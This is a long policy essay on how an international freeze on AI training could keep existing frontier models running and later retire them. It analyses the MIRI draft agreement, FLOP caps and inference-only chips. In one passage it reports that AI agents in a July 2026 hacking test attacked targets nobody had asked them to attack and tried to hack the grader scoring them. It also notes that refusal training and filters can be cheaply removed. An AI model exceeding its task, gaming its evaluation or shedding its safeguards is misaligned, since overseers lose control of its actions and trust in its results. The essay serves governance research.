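# Keeping and retiring existing frontier AI models under an international agreement that stops new training

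## What it would mean to keep existing models for a fixed period

Grandfathering means exempting things that existed before a rule from that rule, temporarily or permanently. States have done this with battleships, nuclear arsenals and refrigerants, and under an international agreement they could do it with frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. The parties would stop training new models above a certain size, allow existing models to run for a fixed number of years, and then withdraw that permission in stages.

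An agreement to keep existing models for a fixed period has four parts. A training freeze bans new training runs above a stated amount of computation. A cut-off date determines which models count as existing, and a model that existed by then can become a retained model, which the agreement allows to keep running. Owners may run their retained models for a fixed period, such as five years. Retirement then ends that permission in stages, which the parties decide at review meetings, scheduled so that they can examine the agreement and change or extend its terms. The parties also need a default rule in case a review meeting reaches no decision. If permission lapses by default, a state that wants to keep a model has to persuade the others. If permission continues by default, whoever wants the model retired has to persuade them, and a single holdout can keep it running where decisions need consensus.

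### Weights, training and use

A small law office might draft client letters with a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. When a secretary types a request, the text goes to a data center where chips hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The weights are stored in a file and, together with software, make up a working model. The chips combine the request with the weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, and send back a letter one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This process, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged, so the same file can serve the next customer. The office never holds the file; it buys access, which the supplier can end.

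The supplier made the weights in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Post-training then changes the model, for example by rewarding good answers, so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and does better at particular tasks. It can add a good deal of ability. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that his company now writes an explicit "safety case" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. A freeze that covered only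 pre-training would let owners keep improving their retained models.

Proposals for a freeze usually measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total over a whole run gives its size. Suppose the law office's model has 10¹¹ weights and went through 10¹³ tokens in pre-training. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token:

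6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Inference takes about two operations per weight per token, so a 1,000-token letter from a model with 10¹¹ weights takes roughly 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The office would have to order thirty billion letters to use as much computation as the training run. (This ignores the computation needed to read the request and assumes that every weight is used at every step, which is false for many current designs.) A threshold on the FLOP of a single training run can therefore cover the training of large models without restricting ordinary use. But the customers of a popular service might well order thirty billion letters between them, so the drafters would have to define a training run and not just count a data center's operations.

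Any cut-off date that the parties announce well in advance gives developers a reason to rush training runs. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards first. If a freeze had set its cut-off at 31 December and treated every run already under way as an existing model, Anthropic would have lost that model because of its safety delay, while a competitor that hurried would have kept its own. A cut-off date in the past removes this incentive, but it forces some owners to switch off models that they built lawfully.

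### Reasons to keep existing models, and reasons to stop

The plainest reason to keep these models is that people already use them. The law office has arranged its week around the drafting tool and may not have replaced a typist who left. Its staff would find it much harder to give up that tool than to go without models that nobody has yet, as a freeze would require.

States would probably sign more readily for the same reason. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump in November as open to "reasonable" AI regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". An agreement that shut down every large commercial model on the day it entered into force would plainly fail that test, but one that left them running for some years might pass. Governments also value the models for defense. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in the same week that the best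 protection against attacks using Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, though that is at least as much an argument against a freeze as it is for keeping existing models.

Safety research is another reason to keep existing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, learning to control such systems during a freeze requires keeping some of them running, at least in laboratories.

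These reasons support a grace period, but it is less clear that they support one that ends. Letting signatories keep their models makes the agreement possible, but it may also make retirement unlikely. The law office will depend on its tool more after five years than it does today, and a government that signed because it could keep its models has a strong motive to vote for an extension at the review meeting.

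But some existing models are themselves dangerous. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra on 1 September as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. In the framework's 2025 edition, that level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. Such refusals come from post-training and from filters around the model, and whoever controls the weights can remove the filters. A cut-off date at the end of 2026 would allow Astra to stay in use, along with the model a law office uses to write letters.

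During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei says they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

This seems to support a freeze more than it supports retirement. Amodei's own worry is about successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet, and a freeze that held would remove most of that risk. A retained model stays roughly as able as it was, and defenders can use it to find and repair the flaws it might exploit, so in cybersecurity the danger may well shrink with time. But this depends on a ban on further post-training, and on owners not giving the model many more chips and better tools. The argument also applies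 poorly to biological weapons, because people can't be patched as software can. The case for an end date looks strongest for particular models with particular abilities, and rather weak for all existing models at once.

### Four meanings of "retirement"

The word covers four different acts, and the law office could not tell them apart, since its drafting tool stops working in every case.

The mildest option is ending public access. The supplier closes the hosted service but may still run the model for its own staff or for a government. It may also train another model on the model's outputs, which is known as distillation. Ending public access would address concerns about criminal customers, but it would not prevent an accident like the one in July, which began inside a company's own evaluation. It also would not stop companies from using models to build better ones. Amodei is worried enough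 about this that Anthropic has promised to keep each newly trained model out of research on raising capabilities for its first 14 days, UA.News reports.

Ending all use goes further, because nobody runs the model, including its developer and the state. But the owner still has the model file on its disks and could quickly load it onto chips and run it again. Inspectors would have to watch the chips, because a closed website is very little evidence that the model is no longer running.

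Under the third form, the owner hands over the weights, or locks them away, under outside supervision. The parties might encrypt the file and divide the key among several of them, so that opening it requires their joint consent. Researchers could get the model back for a supervised study, and a government could ask for it in an emergency. Sealing preserves Amodei's gold mine, but the parties could later quarrel over who may open the seal.

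Destruction means deleting every copy. It is the only one of the four options that the parties cannot reverse by agreement. It lasts only if no copy survives, which is hard to ensure because anyone with access to a model can copy it. It also depends on the freeze on new training, because otherwise an owner could delete a model and immediately start training a replacement.

### The politics in December 2026

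The public argument of late 2026 concerns the speed of new development. In September Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative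 to people. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not say what role government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The US government has refused to slow down. Trump answered the September essay within two days by saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). By November he was speaking of "moderate regulations", but at the summit in Shenzhen he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which would almost certainly cover a treaty (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). His administration has preferred a voluntary accord with six companies, which on 3 December set dates for hiring outside auditors and adopting internal controls (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). In China, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's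 plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI development, as quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' texts (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Before Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and have each side alert the other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these aims limits training runs or the use of existing models. Bessent also said the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

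Pacing new models is a different proposal from retiring old ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Altman also said he did not mean stopping. Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety had kept up. Under that rule, a model with good enough safeguards could run indefinitely. OpenAI also wants a ceiling that rises as safety methods improve. A retirement schedule would instead keep the ceiling on new training fixed and shrink the stock of permitted models. The two proposals could overlap if a regulator with the power to forbid deployment used it against a model already in service.

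Amodei objects to a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The first objection is much weaker if the agreement also binds those states and the others can verify compliance. Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. The second objection is weaker while existing models stay available, but becomes stronger again each time models are retired. If companies can build AI safely, as the third objection holds, a freeze is mostly unnecessary, but Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes they can.

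Anthropic has come closer to talking about a treaty than its chief executive's essays suggest. Scientific American reported that the company floated "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, giving few specifics but citing agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The best known of these, the American-Soviet treaty of 1987, required both sides to destroy missiles they had already deployed, so the comparison raises the question of what should happen to existing models, whether or not the company intended it to.

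No published treaty draft appears to combine a freeze, a cut-off date, a fixed period and retirement in stages at review meetings, although this is hard to confirm. The closest is probably the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which stops large training runs and keeps existing models.

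## The MIRI draft agreement, which stops large training runs and keeps existing models

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft agreement would halt work toward artificial superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers offer the text as an illustration and call its numbers best guesses.

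The United States and China would run the arrangement as the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would set technical rules and coordinate inspections. Other countries could join as parties, and the Council could later add members.

### The limits on training

Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's weights, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The parties promise in Article IV to ban every run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it, open the code and data to inspection, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors can refuse. Smaller runs need no permission.

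The limit on further training of existing models is tighter than the limit on training new ones. Any training of an AI created before the agreement entered into force counts as post-training, even if engineers would normally call it pre-training, and no post-training run may exceed 10²³ FLOP. With approval, a developer could therefore use ten times as much computation to train a model from scratch as to train GPT-6 Astra further. This makes sense because Astra is almost certainly the product of a much larger run already. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate of about 30 trained with more than 10²⁵.

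Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Under Article V, the parties have 120 days to move every set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities (an H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025). Smaller sets stay unmonitored. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread secret training over many small sites.

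An H100 performs at most 989 × 10¹² operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16). If sixteen of them run at 40% of that speed, they reach the post-training cap in about half a year:

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²³ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 183 days

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers (FP8), which the chip processes about twice as fast, and 50% utilization. These assumptions reduce the time to 73 days. The table gives both versions and compares each limit with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model for which they cite an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

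| Limit | Rule | Share of DeepSeek-R1's training | Sixteen H100s, FP16 at 40% | Sixteen H100s, FP8 at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval | 0.25% | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger post-training runs | 2.5% | 183 days | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all larger runs | 25% | 5 years | 2 years |

The paper gives these times for 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP but not for 10²³. The sixteen-chip limit protects the ban on new large models fairly well, because an illegal run would have to stay secret for two years, but it protects the cap on existing models rather badly. A group with half a million dollars' worth of chips and a downloaded model could pass the cap in ten weeks without being subject to routine inspections. Memory would be an obstacle for the largest models, since ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per weight and 1,280 GB therefore covers about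 80 billion weights. But other methods need less memory because they train a small set of added weights and leave the rest unchanged.

The draft's ban on training starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of the one California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. Critics online disagreed about whether the draft's limits are too strict or too loose. One calculated that sixteen H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and suggested allowing 64. Another thought superintelligence might take only 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, in which case no enforceable limit would be low enough to prevent it.

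MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows the right limit on computation. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. It also cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. MIRI imagined that an agreement would take one to two years to take effect, and by then a limit that looks low today would look less so.

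### No end date for existing models

The draft sets no end date for existing models and does not explicitly permit their use. They can keep running because the articles ban training above certain sizes but do not ban use, and the commentary explains that intention. MIRI says more plainly that people may continue to use models created before the agreement, including those above 10²⁴ FLOP, and may post-train them up to the cap. To add a retirement schedule, drafters would first have to write an explicit permission that could expire.

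The agreement has unlimited duration. Article XIV provides for a review conference every three years, with all parties invited. These conferences resemble the review meetings in a staged retirement, but they only assess how the agreement is working. Amendments need consensus in the Executive Council. Existing models therefore stay by default, and either the United States or China could keep them in use indefinitely by refusing to amend the agreement.

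New training runs have the opposite default. Under Article IV of an earlier treaty text, a developer could go ahead if the authority had not replied within 30 days. The November version requires written approval from both countries' inspectors, so a run can't go ahead if either fails to reply. The default for training runs was evidently deliberate, but the agreement never requires a decision about existing models.

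If delay would endanger security, the Technical Body's Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of banned research for 30 days. These emergency powers don't cover models already in service. Article VII perhaps comes closest to a power to retire models, because it requires owners to switch off chips whose use the Technical Body can't verify. That would stop any models running on those chips, but only because an inspection had failed, and the owner could start the same models again in another building.

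The agreement's testing provisions have a similar gap. Article XIII lets the Technical Body require evaluations of models that come from declared training or post-training within the limits. GPT-6 Astra, trained before the agreement and not trained further, seems to fall outside that wording. Yet the commentary on the same article mentions that someone might discover a prompting method that makes "an old AI" much better at something critical. The Technical Body might then want to test the old AI but have no clear right to do so.

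On a literal reading, the draft ends the use of existing models in one case, when a state withdraws from the agreement. That state must give twelve months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and help to certify that it will be unable to deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds". Most frontier models of 2025 exceeded those thresholds.

Appendix C describes how the world might reach such an agreement in six stages, as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It starts with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, followed by annual confidential disclosures about the purpose, abilities, hardware and data centers of "high-consequence" AI systems. Next come negotiated limits, the agreement itself, years of safety research, and finally the safe creation of superintelligence. The stages phase in restrictions, but none of them retires existing models. The disclosures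 could still help with retirement, because a retirement schedule needs a list of existing models. None of the suggested conditions for lifting the halt concerns old models.

### Why the authors let existing models run

The draft agreement lets people keep using existing models partly because anyone can already download the weights of many large ones, and Scher and colleagues don't think governments could prevent their use. They do think governments could prevent large modifications, because these take many chips for a long time.

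The draft agreement is also meant to attract states. A party may keep operating large chip clusters under supervision, while a non-party has no right to buy the chips or the machines that make them. Membership would offer much less if the agreement also shut down existing services. The paper describes its permissive approach as an attempt to balance costs and benefits, and concedes that the balance may not be optimal.

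Inspectors can also tell whether someone is training a new model more easily than they can tell whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data center with slow cables can serve customers but can't practically train a large model. Inspectors could check the cables without reading anyone's requests. Controlling what existing models do would require someone to read those requests, and a law office that sends client letters through a hosted model would have good reason to object.

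Scher and colleagues acknowledge a serious risk that, as long as the chips exist, a state could abandon the agreement and train a forbidden model before others had time to react. If the world decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accept the risk because they expect good verification and determined enforcement to deter states from trying.

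Existing models are the main reason to keep so many AI chips. A company that serves millions of customers needs a large number of chips, and many of them could train a new model if they had faster cables and different software. Keeping even a harmless model therefore helps preserve the means of breaking the freeze. This is a reason to retire even harmless models, but it holds only if someone also removes the chips or switches them off.

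Another weakness is the cut-off date, which the draft sets at entry into force. Governments would probably negotiate for a year or more beforehand, so developers would have plenty of time to rush training runs to completion. The rule would also cover Astra, although it was written with the much weaker models of 2025 in mind.

### What the post-training cap allows

The cap of 10²³ FLOP is 2.5% of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and 2% of the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It would be 0.1% for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap is less strict than these percentages suggest, because changing what a model can do through post-training takes far less computation than pre-training.

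Take the law office's drafting model, with 10¹¹ weights. At six operations per weight per token, the cap covers

10²³ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹ tokens

or about 170 million letters of 1,000 tokens each. The supplier could train the model on every letter the firm has ever sent and use a negligible part of the allowance.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported how much reinforcement learning had improved the already pre-trained base model underneath R1. The model's share of correct answers on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It's hard to say whether the cap would have prevented this. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base, and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which suggests that the additional training took about ten times the cap. But both figures are rounded, and the difference could easily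 be much smaller. Mathematics with checkable answers also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, so this result is weak evidence of how much a model could improve at, for example, legal drafting.

How the parties count FLOP could matter as much as the cap itself. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts the weights according to which attempts succeeded. Making the attempts is inference, which often takes a large share of the computation, and the draft's definition of a training run doesn't make clear whether this inference counts toward the cap. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities, and that nobody understands very well how computation after pre-training affects a model's ability.

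Another loophole is that the cap applies to each run separately, and the articles include no rule for adding up successive runs. An owner could train a retained model with 9 × 10²² FLOP every year for five years and stay under the cap each time, although inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and ten of them could total almost 10²³ FLOP. Drafters could fix this by limiting the total computation that anyone adds to a model after the cut-off date, but they would need records that follow the model from one owner to the next.

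Better methods would also let developers do more within the allowance. MIRI cites a threefold yearly improvement, but that figure comes from research on pre-training and may not apply here. If it did, and if the agreement's ban on algorithmic research failed completely, 10²³ FLOP would achieve as much after five years as 3⁵ × 10²³ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP does at the start. The ban is meant to prevent this. Inspectors would allow only techniques on an approved list in runs above 10²² FLOP, but they would not check smaller runs.

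### Gains without any training

An owner can also improve a retained model's results without changing its weights. The simplest way is to use more computation for each answer, by letting the model work on a problem longer or try it many times. In the same experiment, DeepSeek raised the score from 71.0% to 86.7% by taking the most common answer from a batch of attempts. The draft does not limit how much inference a retained model may do, although the Executive Council could slow the growth of inference by limiting the yearly production of AI chips.

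The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, also affects how well it performs. The harness controls what the model sees, keeps notes on earlier steps, and passes the model's choices to other programs. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context (the text in view at any moment).

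That is a gain of 37 percentage points from software. It was measured on a single benchmark, and other harnesses and tasks may not show the same gain. But a retained model's ability isn't fixed, so a government couldn't measure it once at the cut-off date and rely on the result. A model that fails a dangerous task in 2027 might manage it in 2030 with the same weights, more chips and better software.

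Scher and colleagues haven't fully settled how to treat such improvements. Their definition of methods used to create frontier models excludes any method that does not change a trained model's weights, such as prompting. But their commentary on Article VIII extends the research ban to advances in inference algorithms. A programmer who wrote a better memory system for Astra might therefore be doing either banned research or ordinary software development. If the ban covered it, inspectors would have to police work that needs little more than a laptop and paid access to the model.

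### When an altered model is a new one

Owners often alter their models, so any rule about existing models has to settle when an altered model counts as new. The MIRI draft goes by the date of creation. An AI that existed when the agreement took effect remains an existing AI however much anyone trains it, and every further training run is subject to the post-training cap. The parties therefore don't have to argue about whether a heavily altered model is still the same model.

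The rule also deals reasonably well with a training run that is half finished when the agreement takes effect. Suppose a developer has used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and planned to use twice that. If the latest saved copy of the weights counts as an AI "created" before entry into force, the developer may add at most 10²³ FLOP in a run. If it doesn't count, the run exceeds the ordinary limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft doesn't define "created", but in this case the developer has to stop the planned run either way.

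The draft's rules are harder to apply to distillation. Under its definitions, a model distilled from Astra is a new model, legal up to 10²⁴ FLOP with approval. The computation used to generate the training text with Astra probably doesn't count as training. The new model could gain some of the skills of a model trained with at least a hundred times as much computation. Inspectors would see the training data and might refuse approval, but no article requires them to.

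Developers sometimes average the weights of two existing models to combine their strengths. This produces new weights without optimizing anything, so it may not be a training run.

In the MIRI draft, these puzzles affect only how much computation an owner may use. They would matter much more if models had end dates, because an owner would want a model to count as old enough to keep but new enough to put off its end date. The law office's supplier, for example, might post-train its drafting model every spring, give it a new name, and argue that the five years had started again.

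A rule would stop most of this if it gave any altered version of a retained model that model's end date, and gave a mixture of two models the earlier of their dates. Inspectors could check the records that owners already keep of which version came from which. The rule would be much weaker against distillation, because a model's outputs are ordinary text and can pass between many people before someone trains on them. The parties could extend the end date to any model trained mainly on a retained model's outputs, but they often could not prove where the text came from.

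### Whether the models of 2026 need controls on use

Scher and colleagues qualify their design by saying that governments must control inference as well as training if someone has already trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm through inference or substantially automate AI development. In August 2025, they thought that models "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. MIRI also said, when explaining its thresholds, that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close. Companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

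A year later, the case that the condition has been met is considerably stronger, at least for cyberattacks. OpenAI has put Astra at its Critical level, and OpenAI's agents have broken into a real company without being asked to. In late September, Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reported that AI companies and security researchers were investigating thousands of problematic incidents, and that OpenAI would not release a further model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

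OpenAI made the classification itself, the July attack was not a catastrophe, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. These points weaken the case, but the condition concerns what a system could do, and refusal is a control on inference that the company maintains by choice. The draft wouldn't require the company to keep that control, so an owner could switch off the filters around Astra without breaking any article. Post-training a model to stop refusing would probably take a few million tokens of examples, or around 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model with 10¹¹ weights. That is at least a thousand times less than the amount that needs approval.

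The evidence on automated AI development is thinner. MIRI cites OpenAI's plan to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which implies that OpenAI doesn't have one yet. Anthropic has promised to keep each new model out of capabilities research for its first 14 days, which implies that its models make some difference to that research but doesn't show how much. MIRI doesn't say how much automation would count as substantial.

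Even partial automation of AI research would make a freeze harder to verify. Article IX relies on interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations. Interviews and job tracking don't cover a retained model that searches for more efficient training methods. A state could cheat by having a few trusted people run such a model in a data center that officially serves customers, and inspectors who check only that the chips are doing inference would not detect it.

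The reasoning in the MIRI draft therefore suggests that an agreement signed now should probably also control the use of the strongest existing models. The draft warns that such control gets harder the longer abilities advance before an agreement, and might become impossible. Retirement is the crudest form of control, since inspectors need to establish only that a model isn't running, not what it's working on. Until a model is retired, governments could limit what customers may do with it, which means monitoring their requests, or they could require chips that run only models an authority has approved.

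## Pause proposals that allow only approved models to run

In early October 2026, a team of 26 researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would gradually replace the world's AI chips with chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Manufacturers would switch from making chips capable of frontier training to making these inference-only chips, and states would phase out the older chips as production of the new ones grew. Three members of the team, the Berkeley economist Eichengreen, statistician Fithian and philosopher Holliday, summarized the plan in an op-ed, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They estimate that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training methods become more efficient.

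Earlier drafts limited computation. For example, in 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that capped the computation used to develop a model, which doesn't by itself affect a model that has already finished training. By 2025 advocates of a pause were also suggesting hardware changes, such as chips that enforce a FLOP ceiling or restrict which models anyone can deploy. The MIRI draft keeps ordinary chips and has inspectors watch them, whereas the hardwired pause would remove them, which addresses the worry that a large fleet of chips serving customers could be turned to training.

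### How a chip can hold one model

An ordinary AI chip keeps a model's weights in memory and fetches them whenever it needs them, so its owner can run one model in the morning and another in the afternoon. This flexibility costs time and electricity. If the law office's drafting model has 10¹¹ weights of one byte each, the chips have to read about 100 GB from memory to produce one token. (They can serve many customers with the same reading, which makes the service affordable.)

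A model-specific chip has the weights built in. Its designers start from a finished model and turn the architecture, meaning the sequence of operations that the model applies to its input, into a fixed path through the circuits. They then fix each weight at the point on the path where the chip uses it. Suppose a weight is 5. An ordinary chip loads the 5 into a multiplier that can handle any pair of numbers. A model-specific chip only ever has to multiply by 5 at that point, and

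5x = 4x + x

In binary, multiplying by 4 moves every digit two places to the left, which the wiring can do without calculation. A single adder therefore replaces the multiplier, and a weight of 0 needs no circuit. Designers could instead store the weights in read-only memory beside the arithmetic units, which also fixes them at the factory.

A request passes through the circuits for each layer in turn, and each output token goes back to the start so the chip can compute the next one. The chip still needs some ordinary memory, because every conversation is different. A large model would probably need several chips, each holding some of the layers. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to the online essay *last general purpose chip*, and the law office's model has more weights than that. Eichengreen and his co-authors write that model-specific chips already exist, but give no example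 for a model as large as Astra.

To train a model, chips also have to work backward through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then change every weight slightly:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises, and the learning rate sets how much the weight changes. A model-specific chip can run its model, but it has no circuits for working backward to compute gradients, and its weights are fixed in the wiring. It also can't run a model with a different architecture, so a developer couldn't use it to test a new design.

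The hardwired pause would also allow less specialized chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday explains that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training needs, and that makers could set it up to run only models that have passed safety standards. For example, an authority might digitally sign each approved model file, and the chip would check the signature before loading the weights. Slow connections between chips would also hinder training. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that during training, every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next step can begin.

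These programmable chips need a strict definition. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) focuses on inference chips and found that many can also train models, so a manufacturer's "inference" label would be weak evidence that a chip cannot be used for training.

Even a perfect inference-only chip could help someone who trains elsewhere. Its owner could generate text with an approved model and use that text to distill a new model on hidden chips. Model-specific chips would be much less useful for reinforcement learning, because the attempts a model learns from should come from its latest version, and the chip would keep producing attempts from the original.

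### What the chips' owners would lose

Frontier models currently go out of date so quickly that few companies want to build one into a chip. The three authors argue in Mint that a pause would change that, because a model is worth the investment if nobody is allowed to replace it.

Suppose the law office's supplier spends $1 billion on chips that can run only its drafting model. If a better model arrives after a year, the supplier has to recover the whole billion in that year. If the model stays competitive for five years, the chips cost $200 million a year. But if the parties retire the model after two years, the supplier loses $600 million. With programmable chips, the supplier could load another approved model and lose much less.

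The chip maker would also lose money, because its design, factory tooling and unsold stock suit no other model. The model's developer would lose its license fees.

An end date known in advance would do less damage, since the supplier could set its prices to recover its costs by then. But the supplier would still have an incentive to ask for more time. After five years it has paid for its chips, and any that still work cost little more than electricity and upkeep, so the sixth year could be the most profitable. The supplier might also order new chips in the fourth year and then tell the review meeting that retirement would destroy a recent investment.

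The same chips would also make the freeze considerably easier to verify. An inspector who had confirmed a chip's design wouldn't need to read users' data, such as the law office's letters, to know that the chip wasn't training anything. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, adds that nobody could use inference-only chips to advance the frontier even after stealing or smuggling them. States would have better reason to trust the freeze, but chip makers, suppliers and developers would have a large shared investment in particular models. The op-ed proposes retiring the old chips but not the approved models. That investment is compatible with the op-ed's aim of pausing training, but it would be a serious problem for an agreement that also meant to retire the models.

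Building a model's weights into a chip's wiring would also make the model's faults permanent. A thief couldn't train Astra to stop refusing cyber requests, although he could remove any filters outside the chip. But OpenAI couldn't retrain Astra either if someone found a prompt that got around the refusals. It would have to add more filters or scrap the chips, and the cost of scrapping them would be a strong reason to settle for filters.

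### An American stopgap without new chips

A government could also stop training by telling companies how to use the chips they already have. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sets out four options for domestic regulation. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing capacity for inference for outside customers and to leave idle any capacity those customers didn't use.

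The group describes this option as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. It would apply only in the United States, though the group wants domestic rules to lead to international ones as soon as possible. Because the option needs no new hardware, it is simple to introduce, but a company could also return to training as soon as the rule lapsed. The group also expects companies to stockpile AI-generated data for later training, and engineers to keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

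The rule would make existing models much more widely available. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, gives an example of a company that uses 19% of its computing capacity to serve customers and 64% for research that raises capabilities. If it had to offer customers all but the 7% of its capacity that sits idle, it could serve nearly five times as much inference. Prices would probably fall, and offices would build more of their work around the models. Such a stopgap could therefore make the models harder to retire later, even though it involves no special chips.

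Such a pause would also leave little room for safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pacing rules mathematically, including an all-inference pause that allots no computation to capability or safety research. It also includes a variant that gives safety research the computation freed from capability research. The AI Futures Project would like some safety work during a pause, but warns that regulators would struggle to tell it apart from capabilities work.

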